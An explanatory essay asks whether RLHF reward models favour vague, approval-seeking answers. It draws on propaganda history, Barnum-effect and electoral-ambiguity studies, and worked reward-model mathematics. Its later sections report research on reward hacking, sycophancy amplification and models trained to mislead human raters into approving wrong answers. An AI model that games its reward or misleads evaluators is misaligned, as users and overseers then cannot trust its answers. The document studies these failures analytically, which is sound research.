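# Do reward models learn to prefer vague, approval-seeking language?

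## What are glittering generalities, and how do reward models learn from approval?

A glittering generality is an emotionally appealing phrase that invokes an idea people value and wins approval without supporting information. Common examples are "freedom", "progress" and "the American way". The term comes from writing about political propaganda. The device works because hardly anyone will speak against freedom, and a speaker can praise it without promising anything specific.

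Approval also helps shape language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person picks. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If people tend to prefer warm, vague language, the reward model may score it highly and the chatbot may produce more of it, though nobody intended that. People may also be impressed by numbers, citations and technical terms that they have no time to check, in which case the chatbot would become more detailed but no more accurate.

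### From the Declaration of Independence to the classroom

The phrase "glittering generalities" became famous in a dispute over slavery. In the summer of 1856, the Whigs of Maine invited Rufus Choate, a Boston lawyer and former US senator, to address a mass meeting. He declined in a letter, reprinted in the *Memoir of Rufus Choate*, that urged the Whigs to help defeat the new Republican Party, a Northern party that opposed the spread of slavery. He warned that if the Republicans won, the fifteen Southern states would see a hostile government whose constitution was "the glittering and sounding generalities of natural right" in the Declaration of Independence. Choate had used a similar phrase in an 1851 speech, and someone else may have coined it. In an 1855 letter, he stated his underlying complaint about the Republicans: "Loud in general demonstration, it is silent or evasive on particular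 details."

Abraham Lincoln answered the charge in April 1859, in a letter declining an invitation to a Boston festival for Thomas Jefferson's birthday. He called Jefferson's principles "the definitions and axioms of free society" in the letter, which is now in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln* (1953). Lincoln compared someone who dismissed them as glittering generalities to a pupil who can't be taught any further proofs because he denies Euclid's axioms.

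Lincoln seems to have had the better argument. "All men are created equal" is a very general statement, but it has consequences, and Choate feared it because those consequences could threaten the Union. Since a very general phrase can still commit the person who uses it to something, the label "glittering generality" fits best when a phrase commits nobody to anything.

The modern sense of the term comes from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which Edward Filene and Clyde Miller set up in 1937 to teach Americans to recognise propaganda. That November, the Institute's bulletin published an unsigned article, *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), listing seven common devices. In *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, Sproule (2001) established from the Institute's records that Miller wrote the article. Miller took the material from his own lectures. He described glittering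 generalities as a device "to make us accept and approve, without examining the evidence", and paired it with name-calling, which uses bad words to make people reject something, also without examining the evidence. His examples were "the right to work" and "social justice", phrases that might win support for a labour programme people would reject if they looked at it closely. The Institute later gave each device a symbol, and for glittering generalities it chose a gem that "may or may not have its apparent value" (reprinted in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, 1995).

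The Institute's *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), a book on the radio speeches of the priest Charles Coughlin, illustrates the device with the word "democracy". People who hear a speaker praise democracy think of the ideas about it that they learned at home, at school and in church, and assume that the speaker means the same. One listener may think of elections and another of the right to join a union, so they agree with different propositions, neither of which the speaker has stated. Their agreement lowers what the Institute called "sales resistance". Coughlin could then present his "Corporate State" as democratic, although the Institute considered it anti-democratic.

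The Institute told readers to suspend judgment until they had answered four questions. What does the virtue word really mean? Does the proposal have a legitimate connection with that meaning? Is someone selling me an idea against my interests merely by giving it a name I like? What are the merits of the idea with the virtue word left out? Readers can apply the last question to almost any text, including a chatbot's answer, by removing the pleasing words and checking what claim remains.

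Sproule reports that an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. Scholars were more critical. The seven categories overlapped, so researchers couldn't use them to count how often each device appeared, and experiments found that teaching people about the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing their attitudes. Bauer (2024) argues in *Glittering Generalities* that the Institute used "democracy" as a virtue word for its own progressive politics. If the people who wrote the list could do this, knowing about the device is probably weak protection against it, including for people who rate chatbot answers.

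### Vagueness and its neighbours

Few questions to a chatbot call for appeals to ideals such as liberty. Vague answers are similar to glittering generalities but more common. They make broad statements that commit to little and are hard to prove false. A specific answer makes claims definite enough for someone to check or act on, whether or not they are true.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of the features that reward models overvalue, compares a specific and a vague answer to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat (the fat around the internal organs), which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. A doctor could dispute the specific answer,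 but it is hard to imagine evidence against the vague one, even though it touches on more topics. The vague answer also has little of the emotional charge that a glittering generality needs, and a slogan such as "Exercise sets you free" would be closer.

People often run vagueness together with other faults, and some of these are not always faults:

- A hedge marks uncertainty, and it can sit on a very specific claim. "There is about a 30% chance of rain before noon" is hedged and exact. A hedge may be well founded, or it may be a way to avoid commitment.
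- Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of whether that is warranted. Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample answer praises the user's "insightful question". Flattery of this kind can surround detailed information or none.
- Verbosity is length without a matching gain in substance. The wordy sample answer in the same study happens to mention jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, so it is longer than the plain version and also more specific.
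- An ambiguous statement has two or more separate meanings, each of which may be perfectly definite. "Exercise biweekly" means either twice a week or once a fortnight, and a reader who knew which could follow it to the letter.

If a reward model gives a high score to an answer that is long, flattering and vague, a researcher cannot tell from the score alone which feature raised it. To separate the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing the others as little as possible.

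### From a rater's choice to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices into a training signal. Developers now have several alternatives, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its chapter on RLHF around the sequence of preference data, reward model and optimisation.

A human rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and says which answer is better. Some projects also allow a tie. Developers store each pair with a label on the winner, and a large collection of these pairs is their preference data. The label usually doesn't include the rater's reason, so a rater who chose A after verifying every claim in it gives the same label as one who merely liked its tone.

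Developers then train the reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, it is typically a language model with a small extra network on top, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. To fit the numbers to the labels, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. They take it from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

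P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises this to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

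Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose that raters compare A with B a hundred times and choose A sixty times. The best-fitting difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B), is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. This difference reflects how often raters preferred A rather than how strongly they preferred it, so a slight advantage that every rater notices can produce a larger gap in scores than a serious error that most of them miss.

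### Training against the score

With the reward model in place, developers return to the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this could drag the language model a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. In the notation of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they maximise

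average r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, π is the language model in training and π_ref is the model as it was at the start. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price of moving away. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. In the earlier example, 60% of raters chose A, so A's score leads B's by 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and τ is 1, the ideal trained model gives A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, matching the raters. If τ is 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and A appears about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it can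 still turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly constant pattern in the model's answers. The mathematics is the same whether the raters preferred accuracy or pleasant vagueness.

### Reward hacking and AI judges

Developers want a chatbot to give answers that are, roughly, true and useful. They cannot measure this directly at scale, so they measure approval, and then replace approval with a model's prediction of it. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which training shifts a model towards answers that score high on the stand-in (r̃) while the true objective (r*) gets worse. The everyday use of the term also covers a rise in score that brings no improvement and no harm.

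The survey connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Early in training, a higher score tends to go with a better answer. Later, the language model produces kinds of answers that were rare in the preference data, and the reward model scores these mostly on surface features that raters happened to like. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, sycophancy, inflated politeness and formatting among these features. They do not list vagueness, and whether it belongs there is an empirical question.

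A chatbot could come to give vague answers in two ways. Raters may prefer them, in which case the reward model predicts approval correctly and the mistake is treating approval as a sign of quality. Or raters may dislike vague answers, but the reward model scores them highly anyway because it has learned a misleading pattern. More careful raters might fix the first problem but not the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues report evidence of the second problem.

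Developers also use language models as AI judges. A reward model scores one answer at a time, whereas an AI judge in this role is prompted to pick the better of two. Researchers use AI judges to compare chatbots, and developers can train a reward model on the judges' choices instead of human labels. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward model then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

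### Specific or vague, accurate or inaccurate

An answer can be specific without being accurate, and vice versa. The table gives four possible answers to the question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Regular exercise lowers blood pressure and reduces the risk of type 2 diabetes. | Regular exercise cures type 1 diabetes within six weeks. |
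| **Vague** | Exercise supports health and well-being in many ways. | Exercise does nothing much for most people's health. |

The vague and inaccurate cell is the hardest to fill because an answer with fewer definite claims has fewer ways of being wrong. The example there is false only because it makes a sweeping denial that is untrue on any reasonable reading. A vague answer is therefore fairly safe for anyone who fears correction. The specific and inaccurate answer is riskier, but only if somebody checks it. To a rater in a hurry, it may look like the most informative of the four.

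Whether reward models learn to prefer vague, approval-seeking language thus depends on which of these cells people approve of and which ones a reward model predicts they will approve of.

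## Do human audiences reward vague language?

People readily accept vague statements, especially about themselves. There is much less evidence for the idea behind the glittering generality, that vague words win more approval than specific ones. When researchers ask voters to choose between a vague candidate and a precise one, the two usually do about equally well. The vague candidate wins some match-ups but loses badly when voters can see the candidate dodging the question.

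### A personality sketch that fits everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer reports giving a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, he handed each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. Dickson and Kelly's review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (1985), gives the average as 4.3.

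Forer called such statements universally valid. They are true of nearly everyone, but they cannot distinguish one reader from another because they leave out degree. Almost everybody is self-critical to some extent, for example, and a reader who doesn't know how self-critical other people are can't tell that the description would fit them too.

The students did use some judgment. When they also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, they accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". According to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*, people generally prefer positive statements about themselves and reject negative ones. That may explain the doubts about unrealistic aspirations, although the statement about being self-critical wasn't flattering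 either.

Their overall ratings were less careful. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave a 4 to the test that had supposedly produced it. Across the class, Forer found no significant relationship between students' ratings of the test and the number of statements they accepted. He concluded that people are easier to mislead when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge it statement by statement.

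Forer's result, also called the Barnum effect, has held up. The average rating in replications from the 1970s and 1980s was 4.2, according to a set of course slides titled *The Barnum Effect*. But Forer gave nobody a specific sketch for comparison, so his experiment shows that general statements can satisfy people, but not whether an accurate and detailed sketch would have satisfied them more. The students also believed that their teacher had based the sketch on a real test, and Forer thought that prestige makes people more willing to accept such descriptions.

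### Profound-sounding nonsense

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people how profound they found meaningless sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". They made the sentences by arranging buzzwords at random in a grammatical structure. Some people were consistently more impressed than others, and those who relied more on intuition or believed in the supernatural tended to give higher ratings. The University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound* (2015) reports, as one of the main conclusions, that a general bias towards accepting statements as true may be part of the explanation.

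This research is mostly about who is receptive to empty sentences. It supports the claim that impressive words can earn credit from at least some readers without any content behind them. It doesn't show that audiences in general would choose an empty sentence over a clear one.

### Why ambiguity might win votes

Elections are a harder test because a vague candidate has to beat somebody. Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, treated an ambiguous platform as a lottery over positions. Suppose that voters and candidates have positions from 1 to 7 on a scale of public spending. A voter wants 4, and a precise candidate promises 6. A vague candidate might deliver 5, 6 or 7, each with equal probability. The voter's expected satisfaction with the vague candidate is

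EU = Σ f(a) · u(a)

where f(a) is the probability that the candidate will deliver position a, and u(a) is the voter's satisfaction with that position. The vague candidate's average position is also 6, so the choice depends on how quickly the voter's dissatisfaction grows with distance, d.

| Voter's dissatisfaction | With the precise candidate | Expected with the vague candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
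| d² (risk-averse) | 4 | 4.67 | Precise |
| d (risk-neutral) | 2 | 2 | Either |
| √d (risk-acceptant) | 1.41 | 1.38 | Vague |

For the risk-averse voter, each step away from 4 hurts more than the one before, so the danger of getting 7 outweighs the hope of getting 5. For the risk-acceptant voter, the first step hurts most, so 7 is not much worse than 6 and the chance of 5 is worth a gamble. Shepsle used this reasoning to show how a challenger could beat an incumbent whose position everyone knows. If enough voters are risk-acceptant, the challenger can win with an ambiguous platform centred on the incumbent's position.

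Researchers have commonly assumed that voters are risk-averse, which would make ambiguity a losing strategy. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) discusses another way ambiguity could win, which is that voters may misjudge where a vague candidate stands. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so a voter who wants 4 may assume that the vague candidate means 5. The vague candidate then seems closer than the precise one, and even a risk-averse voter could prefer the gamble. This is close to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's account of how the word "democracy" wins agreement.

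Neither explanation accounts for a voter choosing a vague candidate over a precise one who promises exactly what the voter wants. A vague candidate offers a lottery over possible positions, and no lottery can be better for the voter than that promise. Most would be worse.

Election results alone can't show whether ambiguity wins votes, because candidates are most likely to be vague with audiences that tolerate it. Voters also learn more about candidates they already like, which can make it look as if clarity had won them over. In *Ambiguity and Representation*, Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton present a model in which ambiguity is correlated with winning but doesn't cause it. In the model, the more moderate candidate wins and is also vaguer than would be best for voters.

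### Experiments with vague candidates

To avoid these problems, Tomz and Van Houweling invented candidates and varied how precise they were. In August 2007 they surveyed 1,001 US adults, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. The respondents chose between pairs of candidates. The precise candidate took one position on the scale, while the vague candidate covered three, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Half the respondents saw candidates labelled only with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

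Respondents mostly chose whichever candidate was closer to them. Averaged over all the match-ups, the vague candidate won 50% of the time, with or without party labels. The average conceals some large differences:

- When the voter stood midway between the precise candidate and the centre of the vague candidate's range, 64% chose the vague candidate without party labels and 62% with them.
- When the precise candidate stood at the centre of the vague candidate's range, only 32% chose the vague candidate without party labels and 50% with them.

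In the second case, the unlabelled candidates differed only in precision. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that respondents may therefore have taken the description of the vague candidate as criticism.

They also showed the same respondents matching pairs in which both candidates were precise. Making one of them vague raised that candidate's share by 0.8 percentage points without party labels and by 2.1 points with them. Both changes could be due to chance. The gain was larger among voters from the candidate's own party, at 5.3 points, but this is a net gain of only six people out of 114. These results suggest that this sort of vagueness does a candidate little or no harm, but they are only weak evidence that it helps.

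In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) repeated the main comparison in a preregistered study of 1,593 German voters, using a left–right scale and parties called A and B. The vague party, again shown as a range of three positions, won 49.5% of the choices. When the precise party stood at the centre of the range, the vague party won 51.4%, so the penalty that Tomz and Van Houweling had found in this situation did not reappear.

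Tiemann then described the parties in words, and the vague parties began to lose votes. One group read about a party whose leaders had avoided taking positions during the campaign and would not comment on what they would do in office. Only 25% chose it over a precise rival. In another group, 71% chose the precise party over one whose internal factions were still fighting for control. These descriptions gave voters reasons to distrust the party as well as to be unsure of its position, and Tiemann acknowledges that the design can't separate the two.

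A further result is harder to interpret. Tiemann told another group that there was "some amount of unclarity" about a party and that it stood somewhere within a range of three positions. This party won 40% of the choices, which looks like a moderate penalty for vagueness. Tiemann assigned the party to the left or the right at random, so it should have won about half of the choices if voters didn't mind the vagueness. Tiemann counts the result as no penalty because the less popular of two precise parties had also won about 40%, but that party was centre-right and the sample leaned left.

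Vagueness also brought little benefit in experiments with real politicians. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas used Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 US presidential election as a test case. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two of her leading Democratic rivals, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

These vague candidates all took positions more specific than a sweeping goal such as "a fairer future," which rules out almost nothing. Even a promise to increase services by an unspecified amount rules out more than half of the scale. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that sweeping goals may affect voters differently. In the debates of the 2007–2008 presidential campaign, only about 2% of 489 tax proposals offered aims such as a "fairer" system without naming a particular tax.

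Pleasant but empty phrases may escape the penalty that Tiemann found for silence, because voters often don't notice that they are vague. The University of Mannheim describes research by Lehrer showing that voters tend to recognise silence and internal contradictions as ambiguous but frequently miss empty phrases such as "We need to address the issue."

### The case for concrete language

Research on belief, by contrast, suggests that people find concrete language more credible. In an article excerpted in *Dean on Concrete Language and Truth Claims* (2011), the psychology writer Jeremy Dean notes that people tend to take details and vivid stories as signs of truth. He then describes an experiment by Hansen and Wänke (2010) that varied the wording of a statement but not its amount of detail. One version said that Hamburg holds the European record for its number of bridges, and the other said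 that in Hamburg one can count the most bridges in Europe. Both make the same claim, but the second is more concrete because "count" describes something a person could do. People judged the second version more likely to be true.

Customers also seem to like concrete language. In *How Concrete Language Shapes Customer Satisfaction*, Packard and Berger (2021) reported five studies, including an analysis of more than 1,000 real exchanges between customers and employees. Customers were more satisfied and bought more when employees used concrete words, such as "your black boots" instead of "your item". Packard and Berger suggest that customers took concrete words as a sign that the employee was listening.

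Hansen and Wänke's result is evidence against a general human preference for abstract language. It doesn't show that people reward more specific claims, because the two Hamburg sentences differ in how concrete their wording is but are equally easy to check. Packard and Berger's explanation may also partly account for Forer's result. His students believed that a psychologist had studied them individually, so a general sketch with their name on it may have pleased them for the same reason that "your black boots" pleases a customer.

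### When vagueness wins approval

Vague language seems to work best when listeners can supply the meaning themselves. Tomz and Van Houweling tested this by asking respondents where they thought a vague candidate really stood. When the candidate belonged to the respondent's own party, respondents guessed a position about a third of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range. Without party labels, they showed no such optimism. Since the labels were assigned at random, goodwill towards the party must have changed how people interpreted the candidate's vague position. Forer's students probably did something similar when they thought of times they had doubted themselves, but this is an inference, because he didn't ask what they had in mind.

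Vagueness should also work better when listeners disagree with one another. A candidate whose voters all want lower taxes can simply promise them, but if half want lower taxes and half want better services, a promise of "reform" may keep both groups. None of these experiments varied how much the audience disagreed. Tomz and Van Houweling expect ambiguity to help candidates most where voters' preferences differ widely, and they cite an analysis of US presidential elections by Campbell (1983) that is consistent with this, but such data have the problems described above. Disagreement also explains only why a speaker with a large audience would choose to be vague, not why any single listener would prefer the vague statement.

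What the competitor says matters too, and the evidence for this is more direct. Nasr (2023), in *Varieties of Ambiguity*, asked about 22,000 people in 14 European countries to compare a precise party with an ambiguous one on European integration. Ambiguity helped when no party was offering a popular policy, and backfired when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter. Tomz and Van Houweling's results fit this pattern. When the precise candidate stood exactly where the voter did, at the centre of the vague candidate's range, only 25% chose the vague candidate when no party labels were shown, and 40% when they were. Tiemann reports 49% for the same situation, but only 148 people faced it, and the reported margin of error is far too narrow for so few. A precise rival therefore has to say something the listener wants to hear to defeat a vague statement, and a precise candidate on the wrong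 side of an issue may even make the vague one look attractive.

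## Why might training on approval favour vague answers?

A vague political candidate tends to lose to a precise rival who promises what the voter wants, but training a chatbot on approval differs from an election in three ways that could favour vague answers. Raters may penalise errors more reliably than a lack of content, the reward model combines the choices of people who want different things, and optimisation can turn a small advantage for vague answers into a chatbot that gives them almost every time. The worked examples use invented numbers to show when each effect would favour vague answers and when it would not.

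### Raters may punish errors but not emptiness

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague answers less because such answers are harder to prove false, and that reward models may learn this pattern from the raters' choices. They don't test this explanation.

Suppose that a specific answer makes four claims, each with an 80% chance of being right. A rater gives one point for each correct claim and takes away five for each error they catch. They catch any given error with probability d, and an error that slips past them earns nothing. The answer's expected score is

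4 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × d × 5) = 3.2 − 4d

A vague answer to the same question makes no claim that could be wrong, and the rater gives it 1.2 points for being pleasant and on topic. The specific answer has the higher expected score only if the rater catches fewer than half of the errors (d < 0.5). It averages 2.2 points with a rater who catches a quarter of them and 0.2 with one who catches three quarters, so stricter checking favours the vague answer.

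This is a problem because stricter fact-checking is an obvious remedy for inaccurate chatbots. It arises because the rater checks only for errors. If the rater also took two points off the vague answer for its lack of content, that answer would score −0.8, and the specific answer would score higher at any d below 1.

The result also depends heavily on how accurate the specific answer is:

| Chance that each claim is right | Expected score of the specific answer | When it beats the vague answer |
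|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 − 8d | d below 0.15 |
| 80% | 3.2 − 4d | d below 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 − 2d | Always |

The incentive to be vague should be strongest on questions where the language model is least reliable, and should weaken as models become more accurate.

The evidence on d is indirect, but it suggests raters miss a lot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. So training can lower d. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy, and that an assertive tone affects how people judge errors.

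Raters' reading habits don't suggest much checking either. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) followed raters' mouse movements as they compared answers. The raters re-read an answer in roughly half of the comparisons, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely looked back at the prompt. If raters generally check this little, training on their approval would push chatbots towards unsupported detail. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators did give credit for dense answers with many references and missed factual errors. Error-checking would favour vague answers mainly where raters are experts or have plenty of time.

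The calculation ignores that raters also mark true statements as errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 annotations that crowdworkers made when evaluating generated text, and judged only 45.3% correct. If a rater wrongly penalises one true claim in twenty, the specific answer's expected score falls to 2.24 − 4d, and it beats the vague answer only if d is below 0.26. False alarms therefore help vague answers, which contain fewer claims that a rater could wrongly mark as errors.

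The other complication helps the specific answer. Preference data record only which answer won, not by how much. If the rater picks the answer with more points, a specific answer with two caught errors loses one comparison, the same as an answer with one. At d = 0.5, where the expected scores are equal, the specific answer would still win about 65% of comparisons, and it would win more often than it lost until d reached about 0.8.

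### Everyone's second choice can come first

Now suppose that raters make no mistakes but want different things. People ask a chatbot how to get fit. A third of the raters want a running plan, a third a weights programme and a third a swimming schedule. Each rater ranks the plan they wanted first, the general answer "Find an activity you enjoy and do it regularly" second, and the other two plans tied for last.

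When raters compare the general answer with the running plan, the runners choose the plan and everyone else chooses the general answer, so the general answer wins 2 to 1. It beats the other two plans by the same margin, although it is nobody's first choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a score lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. These raters all understand the general answer, whereas political ambiguity can work because voters read their own wishes into it.

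Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that standard preference learning on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of its rivals. In the fitness example, the general answer's Borda count is 67% and each plan's is 44%.

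The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points. With four answers, each group gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, and half a point to each of the other two. The general answer gets 6 points in total and each plan gets 4. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

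The Borda count can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer another. If runners make up 55% of the raters, with the others split equally, most raters prefer the running plan to the general answer. The reward model still ranks the general answer first because it does so well against the other two plans. The running plan ranks first only when runners exceed 60% of the raters.

Whether it is a mistake to rank the general answer first depends on how much people care, which the labels don't record. Suppose each plan is worth 10 to the third of people who want it and nothing to everyone else, for an average of 3.3. A general answer worth 6 to everybody does more good on average than any single plan, so the reward model should rank it first, but it should rank below the plans if it is worth only 2. The raters would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved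 that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. Here, pooling the raters' feedback removes a specific piece of information because it matters to only a few.

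Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the fitness example, the range could show that raters disagree about the running plan but not about the general answer. They also suggest judging answers by the low end of the range. In one test, on prompts designed to elicit harm, this reduced how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25% to 13%. For the fitness question, it would probably backfire by favouring the general answer, which nobody dislikes.

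The weak point of the pooling argument is its assumption that everyone ranks the general answer second. If the runners would rather read a weights programme than the general answer, and the other groups also prefer each other's specific answers to it, the general answer loses every comparison. The argument also fails if the prompt reveals what the user wants, for example by mentioning a local pool and bad knees, because the reward model then has the context it was missing.

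A chatbot could also ask, "Do you prefer running, weights or swimming?" This would take one more exchange but lead each group to its first choice. However, raters usually judge only the next reply, and a question looks incomplete beside an answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead based preference labels on whether the conversation eventually gave each user the answer they expected. With simulated users and ambiguous factual questions, this method improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4–5% over standard labelling.

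They also observed that existing chatbots often respond to an ambiguous question by assuming one meaning. When asked about "football", for instance, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered about only one sport. Pooling therefore doesn't always lead to a general answer. A factual question may have no general answer that people would accept as a second choice.

### Training can enlarge a small lead

Error-checking and pooling can each give vague answers a higher score. How much this changes the chatbot depends on the optimisation step. In the ideal case, this step multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

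Suppose that the starting model gives a general answer 5% of the time and a specific one otherwise, and that the general answer scores ln 2 higher. The table shows how the result depends on τ.

| τ | Odds of a general answer multiplied by | Share of general answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 98% |

With a low τ, the chatbot almost always gives the same answer, even though it was nobody's first choice. If developers dropped the penalty altogether, an even smaller lead could be enough to produce this result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model that purely maximises reward will always give the answer that 51% of raters prefer and never the one that 49% prefer. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

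Developers can increase the pressure without changing τ. Some restart training several times, each time measuring the penalty from the latest version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds have the same effect as dividing τ by k, so ten rounds at τ = 1 would multiply the odds by 1,024. In its experiments, the reward model's scores fitted the theory. But restarting produced significantly better answers, by the true measure of quality, than lowering τ did, so the formula doesn't fully describe the effect of restarts.

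A more general account of amplification comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their theorem applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, so vagueness can take the place of sycophancy. If a share p of the starting model's answers are vague, ideal training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) among the vague answers, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never gives a vague answer, so training has little to amplify. At τ = 0.1, a general answer that began at one in a million would reach only about 0.1%, even with a lead of ln 2.

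The rest of the formula shows that average scores can mislead. Suppose every specific answer scores 0, while 99% of vague answers score −0.5 and the other 1% score 1, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. Vague answers then score worse on average. If they start at 5% of all answers, gentle training (τ = 1) reduces them to about 3%, but stronger training (τ = 0.1) raises them to 92%, nearly all containing that phrase. A developer who tested only gentle training would conclude that the reward model discourages vagueness.

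Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest.

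Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, can amplify even a tiny scoring advantage because only the order of the scores matters. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are general and all of these score slightly above every specific answer, the selected answer is general 56% of the time when N is 16 and 96% when N is 64.

Real training falls short of the ideal because model capacity and computing power are limited. Developers can also stop training early, though Xiao and colleagues note that this only reduces the distortion, since the target is unchanged. If raters miss most errors and specific answers have the lead, training will increase that lead instead.

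### Raters favour familiar text

Training on approval might also favour vague answers because people like what is familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things they have encountered before and to judge text as truer when it is easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar "typicality bias" in preference data. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability of its wording under a base model, which is a language model that has not been trained on approval.

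Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to its rival went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

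Matching on correctness rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but typical wording may also be clearer, and clearer answers are more helpful. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker pattern in four more datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They couldn't match those pairs on correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one dataset.

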